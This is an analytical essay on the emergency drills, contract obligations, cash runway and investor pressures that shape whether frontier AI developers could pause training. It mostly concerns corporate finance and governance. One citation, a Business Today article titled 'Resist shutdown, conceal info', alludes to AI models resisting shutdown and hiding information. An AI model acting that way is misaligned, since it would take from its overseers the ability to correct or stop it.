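In October 2024 Anthropic made a more specific promise to prepare procedures for three emergencies: a pause in training after a model crossed a capability threshold, a security incident involving a model's weights, and a severe jailbreak of a deployed model. It also promised to "run exercises" to make sure it was ready. The May 2025 version of the policy kept these promises, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so it is safer to assume that they no longer apply. Anthropic does not seem to have published an account of any exercise in pausing a training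 run.

Outside researchers have recommended this preparation for years. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that divides incident response into preparing, monitoring, executing and recovering. In the first stage, a developer chooses the events that will trigger a response and writes a playbook setting out each team member's role. The framework is for models already in service, so a company would have to adapt it for a training run. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, in their 2023 survey of experts on good practice, included the statement that a laboratory should have an emergency response plan, which might involve switching systems off, and should rehearse it.

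### How nuclear plants do it

American nuclear power stations test both their shutdown equipment and their staff on a schedule. Operators measure how fast the control rods, which stop the reaction, drop into the core, and a plant whose rods are too slow has to fix them or shut down. At least every two years, each site holds an emergency exercise that government evaluators observe, and the results are public. A licensed operator who thinks the reactor is in danger has the authority to shut it down without asking management first.

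An AI developer could copy the last of these right away. The rest is harder because a developer has to define what it is stopping each time, whereas engineers have known for decades how to shut down a reactor safely. A plant's exercise also covers hours or days. Nobody can rehearse going six months without training a new model, but a company could at least work through on paper who would have to approve each month's extension.

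### No drill published, and no drill held

A lack of published reports is weak evidence that a company holds no drills. Companies routinely run private exercises for cyberattacks, and a stolen model is a similar scenario. They also have decent reasons to keep the details private, since an account of how staff respond would help an attacker, and future models could learn from it. The confusion in September is somewhat better evidence. Staff who had recently practised responding to a failed automatic stop would presumably have known what to do, which suggests that OpenAI either held no drills or left this case out of them.

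The companies have also gained practice in real emergencies, through OpenAI's halts between July and September and Anthropic's same-day withdrawal of Fable 5. Few drills would have taught the engineers as much. But these events did not test how either company would handle disagreement over a stop, and each learned only about the kind of stop it needed.

Without helping an attacker, a company could publish the date of an exercise, which kind of stop it covered, how long staff took from the alert to the order to stop, and whether an outsider watched. An exercise would be most informative if the chief executive were unreachable or had been told to argue against stopping.

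## What a pause would cost in contracts, revenue and investment

Frontier developers rent most of their computing power under multi-year contracts, so a company that stops training keeps paying for the computers it would have used. The cost of a pause therefore depends largely on the contract terms. Anthropic's terms are the best documented, because it had to describe them to investors when it published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

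Anthropic warned in the S-1 that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The warning appears in a list of 88 risk factors covering 93 pages, by the count in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Lawyers write such lists to protect a company from lawsuits, so investors can learn little from the warning about how large the loss would be. The contracts and accounts are more useful because they contain figures.

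### Paying for idle computers

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will want or whether it will be training at the time. Under its agreement with Amazon, it must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. It must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Deciding that its own models had become too dangerous to train would not give Anthropic grounds to cancel.

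A developer that promises to spend $10 billion with a supplier, uses $5 billion of capacity and then stops for good still owes the other $5 billion. A short pause could cost much less if the supplier adds up the spending only at the end of the contract, because the developer could use less for six weeks and make up the difference later. Yearly minimums would make even a pause of a few months expensive. Press accounts of the Amazon contract give only the overall minimum, so they don't show whether it has yearly ones.

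The table lists Anthropic's largest commitments. The amounts come from the October and November filings, as reported in two Hindustan Times articles, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most of the conditions come from a confidential September draft described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

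| Supplier | Commitment | If Anthropic stops using the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | It keeps paying; neither side can cancel without a default |
| Google | About $121 billion, to 2033 | It pays Google the shortfall |
| SpaceX's AI unit (xAI) | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Under the September terms, it can cancel most of the capacity at 90 days' notice |
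| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | It pays Amazon the shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | It keeps paying, unless Microsoft commits a material breach and does not fix it |

The SpaceX agreement is the only one of the five that a paused company could leave fairly cheaply. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so three months' notice would cost about $9.3 billion. But the agreement has grown by more than a third since the September draft, and the notice period may have changed too.

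Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. Reuters reported $518 billion from the draft filing, about 80% of which cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. MarketWatch's October tally reached $807 billion by including potential spending, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautioned against treating that figure as a measure of fixed liabilities. The amended filing of 2 November put the company's own total at $895.4 billion. For a pause, the timing of payments matters more than the total. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion.

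If Anthropic stopped a training run, it could sell some of the freed computing capacity. It treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it has consistently had more customer demand than it could serve. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers.

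A training pause might also save money. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity to meet demand, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. If it had paused training that quarter, it could have met some of that demand with its own chips. OpenAI's figures for August suggest that developers can reassign chips this quickly, because most of the capacity freed from Astra went to other models that month.

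Safety research could use the computing power freed by a pause in training. Anthropic has said that 6% of its computing power goes to safety work, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. Moving another 6% from training would double that share, and the company would give up only the training that the 6% would have supported.

### Six weeks, in arithmetic

OpenAI's latest reported quarter gives a rough idea of what a complete stop would cost. OpenAI told investors that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic* in The Wall Street Journal. Its operating loss was $12.3 billion, including stock-based compensation, according to the Journal's figure as cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*.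 Its costs were therefore about $19 billion. OpenAI has not itself published the revenue or loss figures.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its filing. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. The table below is a simple calculation rather than a forecast, with six weeks counted as 6/13 of a quarter and every cost assumed to continue.

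| $ billion | OpenAI, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| Costs in the quarter | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| Six weeks as normal: operating loss | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Six weeks without any service: revenue forgone | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Six weeks without any service: operating loss | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Six weeks without training: revenue forgone at once | About none | About none |

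The table's loss figures for a full stop are probably too high. Some costs would fall along with sales, such as the fees Anthropic pays to the cloud companies that resell its models. Stock-based pay uses no cash, and neither did a $2 billion charge in Anthropic's third-quarter costs for matching employees' donations. However, the table leaves out customers who would never come back, and including them would raise the losses.

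Withdrawing every model would hurt Anthropic's financial results more than OpenAI's, because Anthropic earns more from its models and OpenAI was already losing money. But the same sales have helped Anthropic build up the cash to survive a stop.

In a training pause, by contrast, a company would continue to earn revenue from all the models it already sells. If Anthropic's computing spending is split as it was in the first half, about $3 billion of it over six weeks goes to training, research and internal use. If customers bought a tenth of that capacity at the first half's ratio of revenue to serving cost, Anthropic would take in about $2 billion. This estimate is optimistic, since chips set up for training may serve customers less well and Anthropic might not find new customers within six weeks. But a short training pause could still raise a company's revenue while it lasted.

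### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi called this the filing's most striking new fact, since the company still had most of the roughly $141 billion it had raised.

A rough calculation shows how far that money would stretch. Anthropic's committed payments are $69.8 billion in the first year and then average about $116 billion a year to the end of 2030. Its other costs, without the donation charge, run at about $22 billion a year. That assumes computing and infrastructure cost $10 billion in the third quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reported. The cash would then last:

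| What happens to revenue | How long $132 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third quarter's level, as in a training pause that costs no customers | About two and a half years |
| Falls by half | About 20 months |
| Stops completely | About 15 months |

These figures leave out tax, interest, new borrowing, any contract that Anthropic managed to cancel, and the share sale in November. If nearly all of the $81 billion that Tech Trenches reported went to the company, it would add seven to 14 months, depending on the case. Anthropic could therefore afford a training pause of months, and probably of more than a year, so a shortage of cash would be a weak reason to refuse one. A pause of decades, which Scher and colleagues contemplate, would require new contracts.

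Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) cites Anthropic's forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, about four times its pace in the second quarter. The company's commitments look manageable if it meets that forecast, but unmanageable if revenue stays flat.

Lenders might lose patience well before Anthropic ran out of cash. Rating agencies grade its bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned in its S-1 that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, because its revenue depends on how much customers use while many of its costs are fixed. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, each tied to Anthropic reaching a certain amount of computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped expanding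 during a pause, it could miss those stages and lose part of its financing when it needed the money.

### The price of a late model

A training pause costs money later, when the developer's next model arrives after a rival's. Anthropic tells investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS based on Reuters' reading of the draft. It also describes a "continuous and overlapping" series of launches as part of its business. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long contract.

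The growth rate gives an upper limit on the revenue lost to a pause. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that rate the next quarter would bring in about $24.9 billion. If a six-week pause delayed all growth by six weeks, that quarter would bring in about $20.9 billion, or $4 billion less, and the gap would widen by 47% a quarter for as long as that growth rate held. The real loss from Anthropic's delay must be far smaller, because the company still had other new models to sell and much of its growth comes from existing customers finding more uses for Claude. By September, customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

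Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers care how a company's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the quarter before. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentions complaints about data retention in Fable and claims that demand falls in the summer. He expected Opus 5.5 to bring growth back. Growth could easily have slowed this much for other reasons, since a company of Anthropic's size can't keep more than doubling every quarter. But if thezvi is right, a developer can lose growth within a single quarter because its rivals have better products, and a six-month pause would leave plenty of time for that.

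Observer argues that many businesses still use AI for basic tasks that older models handle well, and that several models can do most enterprise work equally well, so customers choose the cheaper one. Such customers wouldn't leave because a developer's next model was late. They might leave over price, however, and a pause in training would stop the developer from training more efficient models, which is one way to cut prices. The Journal reported that some businesses had already moved work to cheaper Chinese systems. This is the best evidence of customers switching in 2026, but a pause didn't cause it.

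There is no comparably good evidence that customers left OpenAI or Anthropic for Google because of a halt. Soon after the S-1 appeared, thezvi wrote that Google's new Argon model was still in its evaluation period and was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. OpenAI told investors in August that its growth had picked up since it launched new models in July, although it was also pausing some training that summer. Neither halt lasted long enough to delay a model by months, so executives' fear of losing business remains untested.

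If Anthropic paused, Google, Amazon and Microsoft could influence how its customers respond. Customers who buy through these cloud companies brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's revenue. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Bloomberg's account of the arrangement, carried by Hindustan Times, mentions no duty on Anthropic to keep any particular model available. That is weak evidence that no such duty exists, since ordinary service agreements often promise customers notice or a minimum level of availability. The larger risk is probably commercial, because all three companies develop their own AI models and Anthropic warned in its S-1 that they could favour these. During a pause, Google would collect its minimum payment from Anthropic and could offer Anthropic's customers Gemini instead.

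### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI's computing commitments were even larger, reaching about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and reportedly about $300 billion from Oracle. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its planned spending on computing up to 2030 to $750 billion, according to a headline carried by *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026), a page on the Chinese business-news site 每经网. Commitments and planned spending are different measures, so the lower figure does not mean that OpenAI had halved its commitments.

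The conditions for cancelling these deals are mostly private. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI, tells investors that its long-term contracts are generally take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers that borrow to build data centres have a strong reason to insist on this, because their lenders want to know that customers will pay. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have obtained much looser terms from its other suppliers.

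OpenAI signed for this capacity on the assumption that its revenue would soon reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The summary also says that the prospects of Nvidia and Oracle depend heavily on OpenAI keeping its promises. Both companies would have good reason to object to a long pause even if OpenAI paid every bill on time, because they are also counting on future orders.

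OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs, so it depends on investors in a way that Anthropic currently doesn't. Its operating losses for the first half of 2026 total $21.6 billion, including some pay in shares, compared with about $58 billion that it had raised from investors by the end of 2025. A funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. OpenAI could pause training for six weeks without needing much new money. A pause that ran into its next funding round would be harder, because the company could not tell investors when its next model would come.

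### What investors did

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, the day Amodei described the company's delay. The rise suggests that investors did not panic, but it is weak evidence that they welcome pauses.

Five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's S-1 had disclosed that the company had postponed a frontier training run by more than a month, so the share price already took account of the delay. The essay added the length of the delay and the transfer of staff. Investors may have been relieved that the stop was only six weeks, or they may have reacted to his proposals for regulation, which could hold back competitors too. The weekend's rumours of a breakthrough against encryption might also have attracted buyers.

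Some of the buyers may have been index funds rather than investors reacting to the news. These funds have to buy a newly listed company when their index admits it, whatever they think of its prospects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that new rules for admitting companies to indexes would already have been applied to SpaceX by the time Anthropic listed. Anthropic had been trading for only 11 days, and any index purchases that day would also have raised its share price.

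Investors reacted badly to other news that autumn. Dagens PS reported that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. Most of the companies affected sell chips or computing, or depend on AI spending, so an industry-wide slowdown threatens them more than a short delay at one customer that has to keep paying. Some investors also cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed details of its finances at an investor event. Slower growth evidently worried them far more than a six-week delay did.

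Anthropic kept launching models as its listing approached. Reuters described Opus 5.5 as an answer to the success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said the call for a slower pace in Amodei's September essay applied to models that could fully automate AI research, not to its current ones. It expected someone to be able to train such models soon. The explanation is consistent with the essay, but it is also convenient, because a company can keep answering its rivals for as long as it believes its latest model cannot fully automate AI research.

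Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look at whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how Anthropic earns money from its most capable models.

Shareholders who opposed a long pause would find it hard to end it by voting. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide how to cast it. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside shareholders could still sell. If that lowered the share price, Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, and the shares and options its staff receive as pay would be worth less.

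Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which would help its directors defend a costly pause in court but could equally help them defend continuing. Its purpose includes "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios, and directors could argue that the world would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind less careful companies.

Anthropic has prepared its investors for short delays but barely for long ones. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but expects the rest of its pacing plan to need the whole industry. He also concludes that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The 14-day wait delays that work slightly, as might a rule Anthropic was considering in November that would require people to review some research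 and development decisions. A year-long pause in using AI to improve AI would contradict what the company told investors when it sold them shares.

### Companies with other income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which would continue if they stopped training frontier models. Alphabet, Google's parent, made an operating profit of about $129 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $83 billion. At that rate, Alphabet earns about $15 billion in six weeks and Meta nearly $10 billion. Either could take a loss the size of OpenAI's in the example above and still break even over six weeks.

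They have less spare cash than these profits suggest. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell to minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because of heavy spending on data centres, according to 每经网. But Alphabet owns much of what it is building and could slow construction, whereas Anthropic has to pay its suppliers the minimum even if it pauses.

Separating AI from the rest of the business would also be difficult. Google uses its Gemini models in its search engine and sells them through its cloud. It could stop training a successor without affecting either, but withdrawing Gemini altogether would disrupt the products whose revenue would fund the pause. Meta sells less AI directly and would lose less revenue if it held back a model. On finances alone, Meta may be the frontier developer best placed to pause, but Mark Zuckerberg, who could order a pause,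 has been sceptical that the industry needs to slow down.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, earns money from rockets and satellite internet, and it already rents chips to Anthropic. A developer that paused could likewise rent its idle chips to a rival, if its contracts allowed it, and recover much of their cost. The rival would then train faster, so the pause might reduce the danger from one company's models while adding to the danger from another's.
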